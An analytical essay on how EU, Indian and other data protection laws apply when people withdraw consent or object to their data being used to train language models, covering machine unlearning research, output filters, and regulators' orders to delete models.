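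Under the CNIL's current advice, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), a person can identify herself with a username, an image, or the address of the page where her data appeared. The company may use these details only to deal with her request, and it may ask for proof only if it has reasonable doubts about her identity.

The advice also covers people who did consent. A company need not keep names in a dataset just so that people can withdraw later, provided it told them this before they consented. That is reasonable if removing the names leaves nothing that identifies anyone. But if the text still describes a woman's job, town and family, she could recognise her own writing and show the company where it is, so the missing name is a weak reason for not letting her withdraw.

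In its 2024 draft, the CNIL said that a scraper must keep the address of every page it copied. The final version only recommends good documentation, and gives an index of addresses as one way to provide it. The change matters most to people like the woman in the friend's post, who would need the address to find the post in a dataset too large to search by keyword.

When someone withdraws consent, her data is harder to find in a trained model than in the training data. The CNIL suggests that a developer that still has the training data search it for her data first, then test whether the model repeats what the search found. A developer that no longer has the training data may ask her for prompts that make the model reveal her data. If the developer cannot rule out that the model memorised some of her data, it should tell her so. Asking for prompts puts a lot of work on someone who may never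 have used the chatbot, and the developer knows far better which prompts to try.

### India reserves both rights for people who consented

India's Act lets people withdraw consent and have their data erased, but it gives them no right to object to processing. Taxmann's *Rights of Data Principals under the DPDP Act 2023*, a legal publisher's guide, describes the short list of rights as a deliberate choice, with most of the protection coming from companies' own duties. The developer therefore needs a legal basis for holding the friend's post, but the woman in the post has no right to make the developer delete it.

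A person who did consent is much better protected. Under section 6 of the Government of India's text, she can withdraw about as easily as she consented. The company must then stop processing her data "within a reasonable time" and make its contractors stop too, unless a law requires or authorises them to continue without her consent. Section 8(7) also requires the company to erase the data unless a law requires it to be kept. As in Europe, processing done before she withdrew stays lawful.

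A person who wants her data erased has a stronger claim if she withdraws consent than if she only requests erasure. Under section 12, a company may refuse an erasure request if it still needs the data for the purpose it originally stated, and a developer planning another training run could claim that it does. Section 8(7), which applies once she withdraws consent, has no such exception.

Even if the government exempted a startup from section 8(7), section 6(6) would still require it to stop processing the data of a person who withdrew consent, and processing includes storage. That person would also keep the right to erasure under section 12.

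The larger obstacle is rule 8(3) of the MeitY rules, which requires companies to keep personal data, and logs of how they processed it, for at least a year after the processing. In the rule's illustration, an e-book shop must keep a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. A schedule lists the purposes of this retention, which mainly concern access by the state, for instance for national security or to carry out a legal function. Because section 8(7) makes an exception for data that must be kept by law, when someone withdraws consent, an Indian company must usually stop using their data within a reasonable time but keep it until the year is over.

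#### Public posts, and posts the author deletes

The Act does not cover the woman's own blog post, item (a), because she made it public. The developer therefore needed no consent under the Act to use it, so there is none for her to withdraw, and the sections on withdrawal and erasure do not apply.

Deleting the post does not amount to a withdrawal either. The Future of Privacy Forum has asked whether the Act applies to data that is no longer public, and the question remains open. Even if the Act starts to apply on the day she deletes the post, and the developer then needs a legal basis for keeping its copy, she could not demand erasure and could only complain to the Data Protection Board.

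Under the GDPR, the post was always personal data, so she can object before or after deleting it. Deletion alone is not an objection, because it does not notify the developer, but she could cite it as a sign that she no longer wants the post in circulation.

#### Brazil, South Korea and Canada

In Brazil, processing done before a person revoked her consent remains valid until she asks for deletion. South Korean law lets people withdraw consent. It also lets them demand that a company suspend processing, even if they never consented. Canada's federal law allows withdrawal on reasonable notice, subject to legal and contractual restrictions.

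### Does withdrawal reach the model?

So far the duties concern data in files. Privacy advocates can argue that withdrawal must also reach the trained model:

1. The woman's consent has ended.
2. A company that relied on her consent must stop processing her data when it ends.
3. Keeping or running the model is processing her data.
4. The company must therefore stop keeping and running the model, at least until it has removed her data from it.

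Premise 1 is a fact about her. Premise 2 is the rule in both laws, though it is open to some argument in Europe, where a company must erase data after a withdrawal only if it has no other legal basis. A developer might say that it now relies on legitimate interest for the finished model. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to process data fairly, because the developer had told her that the choice was hers. India's Act does not include legitimate interest as a legal basis, so a developer could not make this switch there.

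The dispute is about premise 3, which depends on whether the weights contain her personal data. If the company gives the model the opening of each text she wrote and it never completes one, that is some evidence that the premise is false in her case, though other attacks might still extract her data. If the model completes one of her texts, it has stored that text in some form, and storage counts as processing under both laws. Keeping the model would then be enough for the premise, even though it is less clear that running it always processes her data, since most requests have nothing to do with her.

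A developer who has to concede premise 3 for a particular person still has two replies.

#### "Within a reasonable time"

Section 6(6) of India's Act gives a developer a reasonable time to stop processing a person's data after she withdraws consent. The developer could argue that, for a model, this period lasts until the next planned training run, when it can leave her data out at little extra cost. This argument is fair if the run is a few months away and the developer prevents the current model from repeating her data in the meantime. It fails if no run is planned, because the developer is then asking for an indefinite period.

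Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond to a person's request. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person about the extension. The CNIL accepts that a developer may handle several requests together by retraining periodically. If the developer cannot retrain within the maximum of three months, it may use output filters until the next training.

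#### Feasibility

The other reply is that retraining a large model for one person costs far too much. French guidance gives this considerable support. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR*, which announced its final recommendations in February 2025, describes the regulation as balanced enough to deal with AI's particular difficulties. In its advice on rights, the CNIL regards retraining as the most effective answer but lets a developer use other measures if retraining is disproportionate. The developer weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm if the model disclosed it against the money, staff, computing and energy that retraining would take.

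Two of the CNIL's examples illustrate the weighing. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, an insurer's model trained on real claims reveals the settlement one customer received. The developer must in principle offer her a solution, even though she had not objected to being in the training data.

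The stricter 2024 draft said that developers should consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate, and it did not offer filters as an alternative. In the final version, the CNIL accepts filters if the developer shows that people cannot get around them. It prefers that developers use general rules to stop a model from producing personal data, rather than a list of people who have objected, because gaps in the answers could reveal who is on the list. It also warns that if techniques improve, developers may later have to grant requests they can refuse now.

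This approach suits objections well, because Article 21 lets a company's compelling reasons prevail. It suits withdrawn consent less well, because neither Article 7(3) nor Article 17's consent provision mentions the company's costs, and the CNIL's balancing treats erasure as largely a consequence of objection. A person who withdraws consent therefore has a good argument that the company may not weigh its costs against her wishes. India's section 6(6) doesn't mention cost either, although the word "reasonable" leaves some room to consider it.

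Section 6(5) of India's Act makes a person bear the consequences of withdrawing her consent. A developer might also argue that one consequence is that a trace of her remains in the old model, but the Act's illustration does not support this. In the illustration, a shopper may lose access to an app but must still receive the goods she has paid for, so the continued processing benefits her.

The strongest objection to applying withdrawal of consent to trained models is practical. If any one of ten million contributors can have a model taken down, no sensible company will ask for consent, and scraping will become even more attractive. This is a good reason for lawmakers to reconsider how withdrawal should work for models, but it does not show that the present rules contain an exception. The objection is also weaker when the developer could have removed names before training or tested for memorisation,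 and did neither.

The argument therefore succeeds only for people whose data the model can be shown to contain. The developer must act on their withdrawal, though how will depend largely on what is technically possible. For everyone else, withdrawal affects the dataset and later training but not the existing model.

### A withdrawal in July 2028

Suppose that in January 2028, when the main duties under India's data protection law will be in force, a language-learning app asks the woman whether it may use her written exercises to train a tutoring model. She ticks the box to consent. Her exercises describe her family, her job and a quarrel with her landlord. The company trains the model in March and releases it in June, both inside the app and as a download for schools. She withdraws her consent in July, and the company trains a new model in December.

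The example assumes that the January request clearly mentioned AI training. The Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva warns in *How Does the DPDP Act Regulate AI Training and Automated Decision-Making* that companies should not assume that consent given for one purpose covers unrelated training. If the request had mentioned only marking her exercises, the March training would never have had valid consent.

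| What the company has | Duty under the GDPR | Duty under India's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset | Delete her exercises without undue delay | Stop using them within a reasonable time, keep them until at least March 2029, then erase them |
| Backups | Delete them too; the GDPR has no exception for backups | The same year of retention, then erasure |
| The model released in June | No duty if it contains none of her data; otherwise remove the data or, on the CNIL's approach, filter the answers if retraining is disproportionate | Stop any processing of her data in it within a reasonable time; no authority has said whether weights count |
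| Copies held by others | Tell each recipient about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Make contractors stop and erase; no general duty to tell other companies |
| The December training run | Leave her exercises out | Leave her exercises out, even though the company still has them |

The March 2029 date comes from the retention rule, which counts a year from the date of processing. If the company used her exercises again in June to test the model, the year would run to June 2029. Under a literal reading of the rule, the period would never end, because storing data is itself processing and each day of storage would restart the year. The rule makes sense only if the year runs from the last active use.

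During that year, the company may keep the exercises only for the purposes in the schedule, which do not include training a new tutoring model. It should therefore move them out of the training dataset into separate storage, because an engineer could otherwise include them by mistake in December.

Companies often cannot remove one person's files from a compressed backup archive. In the EU, a company has a reasonable case for waiting until the backup is overwritten if that happens every few weeks and the company makes sure that restoring a backup does not bring the files back into use, but not if it keeps the archive for ten years.

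#### The schools' copies

The schools that downloaded the model in June received it while her consent was valid. If the model contains her data, every download after July is a new disclosure without a legal basis, so the company should replace the file. The CNIL recommends that developers provide updated versions, require customers by contract to use them, and encourage anyone with an older version to delete it. For shared datasets, it recommends recording who downloads them and using licence terms that require recipients to carry out erasures and objections as well. These measures don't help much if the company published the weights for anyone to copy and kept no record of who did.

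In India she may have to pursue copies of the model herself. Since she consented, section 11 lets her ask which other companies received her data. But she can request erasure only from a company she gave consent to, and that probably doesn't include a school that downloaded the model. If she could show that the weights contain her data, she could complain that the school has no legal basis for processing it.

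#### Training the next model from the old one

In December the company may build on the June model, either by training it further or by using it to generate practice exercises for training the new model. Anything the June model had memorised about her could then pass into the new one, even if her files were left out of the December dataset. The company would therefore have to test the June model for her exercises first, or start from a version that was never trained on them.

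#### Other dates, and no consent

If she had withdrawn in February, the company would have had to leave her exercises out of the March training, and no question about the model would have arisen. In its 2024 draft, the CNIL recommended a reasonable pause between building a dataset and training on it, so that people could act in time. The final version omits this advice and instead urges developers to anonymise the training data or, failing that, to make sure the model is anonymous. A pause is a small burden for a developer compared with retraining, so it is a pity the CNIL dropped it.

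The result also changes if the company scraped the friend's post in January instead of asking the woman for her exercises. In the EU, she could object in July, and the company would have to delete the post from its dataset unless it had compelling reasons to keep it. It would struggle to show such reasons, since one post adds almost nothing to a model. Cost would be a much stronger argument for leaving the model unchanged than for keeping the post in the dataset. In India, she would have no right to object or to have the post deleted, and the December training could include it again unless the Board intervened. She would therefore have more control if she had agreed to training than if the company had never asked her.

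### What developers' objection forms promise

Large platforms offer forms and settings that are easier to use than Article 21 because people need not explain their situation, but the platforms also tend to promise less. Meta's promise in the Cologne case, for example, covers later training but does not commit the company to changing an existing model. Meta's form also gave the woman no way to exclude the friend's post.

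According to the Data Protection Commission, LinkedIn told its members about their right to object and put an opt-out in their account settings. The regulator required the company to report within five months on how well its safeguards were working. Such a setting can keep a member's posts out of future training, but people without an account can't use it, even if members write about them.

Regulators have focused on making it easier to object before training begins. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC secures GDPR safeguards for Meta’s EU/EEA LLM training* (2025) lists expanded objection rights among the results of talks between Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and Meta. The DPC's September 2026 report on supervising AI discusses the right to object as a separate topic, alongside legal basis and data minimisation.

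An opt-out form does not meet all of a company's obligations under the GDPR, however. Someone who switches off training in her settings in July opts out of a model trained in December. If she also objects under Article 21 and asks for erasure, the company must decide whether to delete her posts from its existing dataset, and must answer her about the model it is already running. The CNIL wants companies to say whether they have understood a request to concern the dataset or the model, and to explain when deleting data from the dataset will not change the model, or will not change it yet.

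## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Suppose the company behind the language-learning app discovers, after the woman has withdrawn her consent, that its June model can complete one of her exercises. It can train a new model without her data. If it planned ahead, it may be able to retrain only the part of the model that was trained on her data. It can also adjust the existing weights until the model no longer seems to retain her data, or leave the weights alone and block answers that contain it. Only the first two options reliably remove her exercises' influence.

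### Retraining without the data

To retrain, the company deletes her exercises from the dataset and runs the whole training again. The new model never processed them, so they cannot have affected its weights. Researchers judge other methods by how closely they match this result. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires an exact match: training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. It compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data give different weights. An inspector therefore cannot check for forgetting by comparing the weights of two models.

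Retraining the model without her exercises costs about as much as the original run, because training time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data and one person contributes very little of it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. That is too strong for a single run, since developers keep training new large models, but it is fair for retraining after every request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that a developer could handle many requests in one run, but might still have to retrain the same model many times. A small tutoring model is much cheaper to retrain, so the company with the app has a weaker excuse for not doing so.

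Retraining also removes only the data the company finds. If another site quoted the friend's post, that copy stays in a scraped dataset and the company trains the new model on it. The scope of a request can also be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with that person in the background.

### Training in shards

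Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to get the same guarantee with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The developer divides the dataset into shards and trains a small model on each, with no exchange between the models. The system combines their outputs to answer a question, for instance by majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's record.

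With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining 5% of the whole. For K requests and S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards and fifty requests, that is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

| Requests handled together | Expected share of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 60 | 95% |

The calculation assumes that each request concerns one record in one shard, that requests are spread randomly across the shards, and that the developer handles them in one batch. If the developer handled fifty requests one at a time, it would have to retrain a shard containing 5% of the data fifty times, which is about two and a half times the work of the original training.

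The first assumption does not hold for data scraped from the web. If ten pages mention the woman and are assigned to shards at random, her request alone affects about 40% of the shards. The operator of an app with user accounts can avoid this by keeping each user's files in one shard, but a company that scrapes the web usually can't, because it doesn't know whom its pages are about.

The developer can reduce retraining a little further by slicing, which means training each shard's model on its data in portions and saving a copy of the model before adding each portion. After a removal request, the developer restarts from the last copy trained without the record. On average, this cuts the retraining of a shard by at most a third.

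In the original experiments, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs whose correct label was among its top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each small model was trained on too few examples of each category.

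Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings from sharding disappear once requests exceed three times the number of shards. They thought this would rarely matter, because real deletion requests seemed to concern about one record in a million. But at that rate, *CuraWeb*'s 39.1 billion documents would lead to about 39,000 requests. A developer that handled them together would need more than 13,000 shards to save any work, and the model trained on each shard would then learn very little.

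There are other reasons large language models are seldom trained this way. A developer has to choose the shards before training starts, so it cannot apply the method to an existing model such as Llama 3, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Majority voting was designed to choose among a few labels, and *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace it for other tasks. A text generator would also have to run every small model for each word it writes. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still uses an image classifier.

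As a compromise, the app company could start from an existing language model and use shards only for its users' exercises. When Bourtoule and colleagues ran a comparable test on images, starting from a model already trained on public pictures, using ten shards lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This approach would make it easier to remove the woman's exercises, but not the friend's post if the developer of the underlying model had scraped it.

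### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer gives the software a "forget set", such as her exercises, and usually a sample of material to keep. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse, often while penalising changes in how it handles the rest. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or scramble its internal representation of the forget set. All of these methods need far less computing than retraining.

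In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 methods for removing data from a trained model, using real personal data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron that an American regulator had made public. They then tried to make the model forget a fifth of the personal details in the emails. To check whether it had, they asked it for the details directly, trained it briefly on 50 examples, and asked again.

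| Model | Details recovered by asking | Recovered after brief further training | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Negative preference optimisation, a related method | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU, which scrambles internal representations | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

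Gradient ascent looks almost as good as retraining when the test uses only direct questions. But the further training restored more than half of the details for 17 of the 19 methods. RMU held up best, but it reduced the model's score on the news questions by about two-thirds, compared with only about two points on a broad test of general knowledge. A few methods made the details easier to recover even before the further training. One that replaced the true answers with wrong ones raised direct recovery to about 41%.

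These figures should not be read too literally, because even the retrained model scored 13.1%. Work email addresses often follow a pattern that a model can guess, and Llama may also have seen the Enron emails in its original training, which the researchers did not repeat. The fair baseline is therefore about 13%, and most methods remain far above it.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by inventing 400 people with birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes. They trained two models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorise these details, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one method, DeepSeek-7B produced only nonsense when asked for the postcodes. With full access to the model, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of that material, because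 unlearning had left a recognisable trace in the model's probabilities. The same technique recovered no such material from a model retrained without the details. The postcode test covered only five people, so the exact percentage means little, but tests on the other details and the second model gave similar results. Unlearning settings that resisted recovery often made the model less useful in general.

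A developer can also miss a failure by testing too narrowly. Many tests use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that, for one method, asking the questions in another language could change the conclusion about whether a model had forgotten. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that a model often still answers questions about records similar to the one it has unlearned. This matters when several pages tell the same story about one person.

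Even routine compression might undo unlearning. People often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning has changed the weights by less than the rounding steps, the compressed model may be the same as if no unlearning had taken place. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes rounding among the recovery methods in its benchmark, which scores forgetting, recovery and remaining usefulness together. Hu and colleagues found that rounding alone restored little of their invented private data, so the danger may be greater for general facts than for numbers and codes.

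Damage to a model's other knowledge is also easy to overlook. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 methods on four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and measured changes to the targeted material, to related material that the model should keep, and to unrelated text. Methods with similar forgetting scores had very different side effects. When one method, RMU, removed hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, the model predicted unrelated text as well as before, but its perplexity on related text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, rose about a hundredfold. Three other methods hardly changed the model.

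These models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and researchers usually made them memorise the data shortly before trying to remove it. A large model may store details from its main training differently, which could make them easier or harder to remove. Methods are also improving. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents one that resists relearning better than several older ones, though it still falls short of retraining. For now, a company that has used approximate unlearning can tell the woman that its model is less likely to repeat her exercises, but it should not claim to have deleted them.

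### Blocking the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. A company can add one within days without reducing the model's abilities, but her data stays in the weights, and the schools that downloaded the June model could run it without the filter. Approximate unlearning has an advantage here because it changes the weights themselves, so any copy of the altered model includes the change, although someone who has the file can try to reverse it.

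Bogen and colleagues observe that a company may have to keep the information it wants to suppress, because a filter may need it to detect matches. They recall that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate pictures of themselves so that it could find and remove copies. A woman who has just withdrawn her consent may reasonably object to the company permanently keeping a list of phrases from her exercises. France's CNIL prefers general rules, which don't require such a list but will miss some answers that should be blocked and block some harmless ones.

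### When removed data comes back

Even if a person's data is completely removed from the training set, a model can still produce it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned what phone numbers look like and can generate one that its developer removed. In a more worrying example, a user enters a person's age and address, and the model correctly infers her health from what it learned about many similar people, although it never saw her records. They conclude that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals, and that neither can replace the other.

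In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) accept that a retrained model may still predict deleted data, but do not count this as a failure. They call deleting a person's data "untraining", which should remove only what the model gained from those examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. One way to measure the gain is the difference in the probability of predicting an example correctly between a model trained with it and one trained without it. If a model completes a sentence from the woman's exercises 60% of the time, and one trained without them does so 5% of the time, her exercises account for 55 percentage points, and untraining should bring the figure down to 5%, not zero.

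This distinction fits a withdrawal of consent well, because she withdrew permission to use her exercises. It doesn't settle what the company owes her if the model still produces something true and private about her. That output is personal data however the model arrived at it, so the company may still need to filter it even after a flawless retraining.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that policymakers should decide what counts as reasonable best efforts. A regulator could check whether a company removed the data it could find and took sensible steps to prevent related outputs, without imposing a massive fine if a similar output still appeared. Their argument is persuasive for outputs, since nobody can foresee every question users will ask. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model is also demanding but not absolute. The argument is weaker for data that the company knows its model has memorised,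 because the company is then leaving a copy in place and has to justify that by the cost of removing it.

### Filters now, unlearning later

The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scraping rely on filters for now and treat unlearning as a longer-term option. The board says unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can guarantee the deletion of specific data. None of the approximate methods in the recent tests comes close to guaranteeing this. Retraining does guarantee it for every copy the developer finds, and so would SISA, which the guidelines do not mention.

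Filters alone are not enough, because the guidelines also require the model to resist extraction attacks. Approximate unlearning could help when used alongside filters, provided the developer tests it against deliberate attempts to recover the data. Several of the methods that failed in *PrivUn* would have passed a test that only asks the chatbot about the woman's illness.

These requirements cover only special-category data that a developer has scraped by accident. For the friend's news about her job, limiting memorisation is only one possible safeguard in the balancing test. The guidelines don't cover the exercises she gave to the app, because the company collected them from her directly.

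## What happens to a model trained unlawfully

Training that took place before a person withdrew consent stays lawful, but a company that never had a legal basis broke the law by training the model at all. Suppose France's CNIL finds that the startup in Lyon could not rely on legitimate interest to train on gossip about private people, because it had left their names in. The startup's chatbot is already on sale and has memorised some of the gossip, including a friend's post about the woman's divorce.

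The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models considers three scenarios for an unlawfully trained model: the developer keeps using it, another company deploys it, or the developer makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The opinion covers only the lack of a legal basis for training, not other breaches such as failing to inform people.

### If the model still contains personal data

If the startup keeps running its own model, the unlawful training does not automatically make that use unlawful. The authority considers whether training and running the model serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. If the startup relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. If the authority orders the startup to erase the gossip, the startup may not keep processing it in the model.

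The startup would probably lose, because the weights still contain some of the names that made the training unlawful. Even if it filtered the chatbot's answers, it would still be storing the gossip, and it would have no better justification for storing it than it had for collecting it.

Now suppose that a bank licenses the model for customer service. The bank is responsible for its own processing and must be able to show that it is lawful. Under the opinion, it should check:

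- where the training data came from, and whether any of it came from a data breach;
- whether an authority or a court has found that the training broke the GDPR;
- how serious any breach was, and what risks the bank's use creates for people whose data is in the model;
- whether the developer built in filters or access limits that the bank cannot bypass.

The check must be more thorough if the bank's use is riskier. If the EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk, its provider must declare that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it does not prove compliance. The developer may also have to tell the bank about any data it has to erase.

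An official finding that a model was trained unlawfully matters most, because a bank using the model could not claim that it didn't know. But European authorities have made so few final decisions on AI training that the bank will usually find none about the model. If the developer also doesn't disclose its data sources, the bank has little else to check.

### If the model is anonymous

If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it. The unlawful training then has no effect on later use, even by the company that broke the law. The GDPR still covers personal data that users type into the system, but the unlawful training does not make processing that data unlawful.

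A company could scrape leaked medical records, train a diagnostic model that memorises none of them, pay a fine and keep the product. This seems to reward unlawful collection, because a competitor that asked patients first would have spent more and obtained less data. Writing mainly about copyright, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no later fix can cure unlawful training. Even if a fix made the model behave exactly like one that never had the data, they say, the developer would be like a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft. They add that a court may have to take away the developer's gains and, in some cases, the model.

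The EDPB accepts part of this argument, since authorities can still penalise the training. A company also has to prove that its model is anonymous. In their presentation *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, Jambert and De Cicco (2025), two members of the board's secretariat, warn that "the bar is high". General-purpose chatbots will hardly ever meet that standard, so the objection mainly concerns narrow models such as the diagnostic one.

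For narrow models, the objection is partly right. A model that contains none of the patients' data cannot expose them, which is a good reason to allow its use. But the fine then has to remove the company's profit. Article 83 of the GDPR caps fines for processing without a legal basis at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and lets authorities consider what the company gained. If the model is worth more than the maximum fine, the company still profits from breaking the law. Deleting the model would solve this, but the GDPR's express power to order erasure covers personal data, and an anonymous model contains none. The opinion says that authorities can still take corrective measures over the training, but not whether these could include destroying an anonymous model.

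Italian law may be stricter. The EDPB points to a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the rules. It is unclear whether running an anonymous model counts as using the data it was trained on.

### Which powers authorities have used

| Power under the GDPR | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|
| Fine | Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the decision; four countries fined Clearview AI, which does not appear to have paid |
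| Temporary or permanent ban on processing | Italy, against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| Erasure of data | Italy, Greece and France ordered Clearview to delete data about people in their countries |
| Erasure of a model | No known case |

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also looked into ChatGPT in 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 none had published a final decision on the period of ChatGPT's launch. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained promises from Meta and X instead. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of data to China, so a general reluctance to impose fines does not explain its approach to Meta and X.

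### Orders to delete a model

The clearest precedents for ordering a company to delete a model come from the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it "in whole or in part", as quoted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

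Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on, when it was on by default for most of them. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses. Under the settlement, it had to delete the closed accounts' photos, the facial data of users who had not expressly consented, and every model developed with users' photos, including those that also used public data.

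In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled FTC allegations that they had collected data without parental permission through a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. The case rested on a children's privacy rule, but US law treats a breach of that rule as an unfair or deceptive practice.

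The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. In its December 2023 settlement with the FTC, Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. According to the law firm Mintz, this was the agency's first use of its unfairness power against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The case is a weaker precedent for scraping, because most of the harm came from how Rite Aid used the system. Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes deleting models built on unlawful data from deleting models that cause harm in use, and considers the remedy often inappropriate.

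The FTC's orders to delete models, such as the one against Everalbum, would be hard to extend to a company that scrapes the web. Everalbum broke promises to its own users, but a scraper has usually made no promises to the people whose data it collects. The FTC would therefore have to show that the scraping was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that those people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The companies that received these orders also settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC may order a model's deletion.

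The FTC does not appear to have ordered another company to delete a model since its leadership changed in January 2025. Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* describes the agency as less interested in the use of personal information for training. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to a third party, contrary to its privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its practices but does not require anyone to delete anything. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

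The recipient, the facial recognition company Clarifai, deleted the photos and the models trained on them anyway. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), it did so after the settlement, about twelve years after it received the photos, and nobody knows whether models derived from the deleted models still exist elsewhere. The FTC cannot fine a company for this type of violation, according to the article, so without a deletion order the settlement cost OkCupid very little.

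South Korea provides a precedent under data protection law. In January 2025 its regulator, the PIPC, ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers on whether they would have enough money for purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had supplied data on about 40 million users without valid consent. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts the order with the approach of European authorities, which have focused on the underlying data. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that a Seoul court upheld Kakao Pay's fine in June 2026 because users had agreed to identity checks and billing, not to scoring. That case did not concern the order against Alipay. It is also much easier to order the destruction of a scoring model built entirely on one company's customer records than of a chatbot trained on billions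 of pages.

### One person's data and a model used by millions

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful record could require deletion of a whole model even if it added nothing to the model's value. Ordinary disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up only the gains linked to their wrong. Wilf-Townsend thinks courts should consider how culpable the company was, how deletion would affect each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. He also worries that private claimants could use the threat of deletion to turn a small claim into one that endangers the whole company.

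The EDPB's approach is already closer to this than to the FTC's. An authority should first consider erasing the part of the dataset that the company processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, it may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It weighs the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider that the company could retrain the model.

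If the woman's post were the only unlawful item, destroying a chatbot that millions of people use would be plainly disproportionate. The startup could delete the post from its dataset, filter the chatbot's answers and train the next model without the post. But the authority may also consider other unlawful items in the dataset. If 1% of a dataset the size of *CuraWeb* were unlawful in the same way, that would be 391 million documents. A company that commits millions of breaches should not escape a serious remedy because each one is trivial on its own.

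Authorities also have options between requiring a filter and ordering immediate deletion. They could give the startup six months to train a replacement on lawful data and then require it to delete the old model. That would cost far less than shutting the service down overnight, especially since developers replace their models often. A careless company has a much stronger claim to this extra time than one that deliberately used stolen records.

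An authority that does not properly assess fault and proportionality risks losing in court. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon for this reason in March 2026, although it largely agreed that the company had broken the GDPR.

### Weights that nobody can recall

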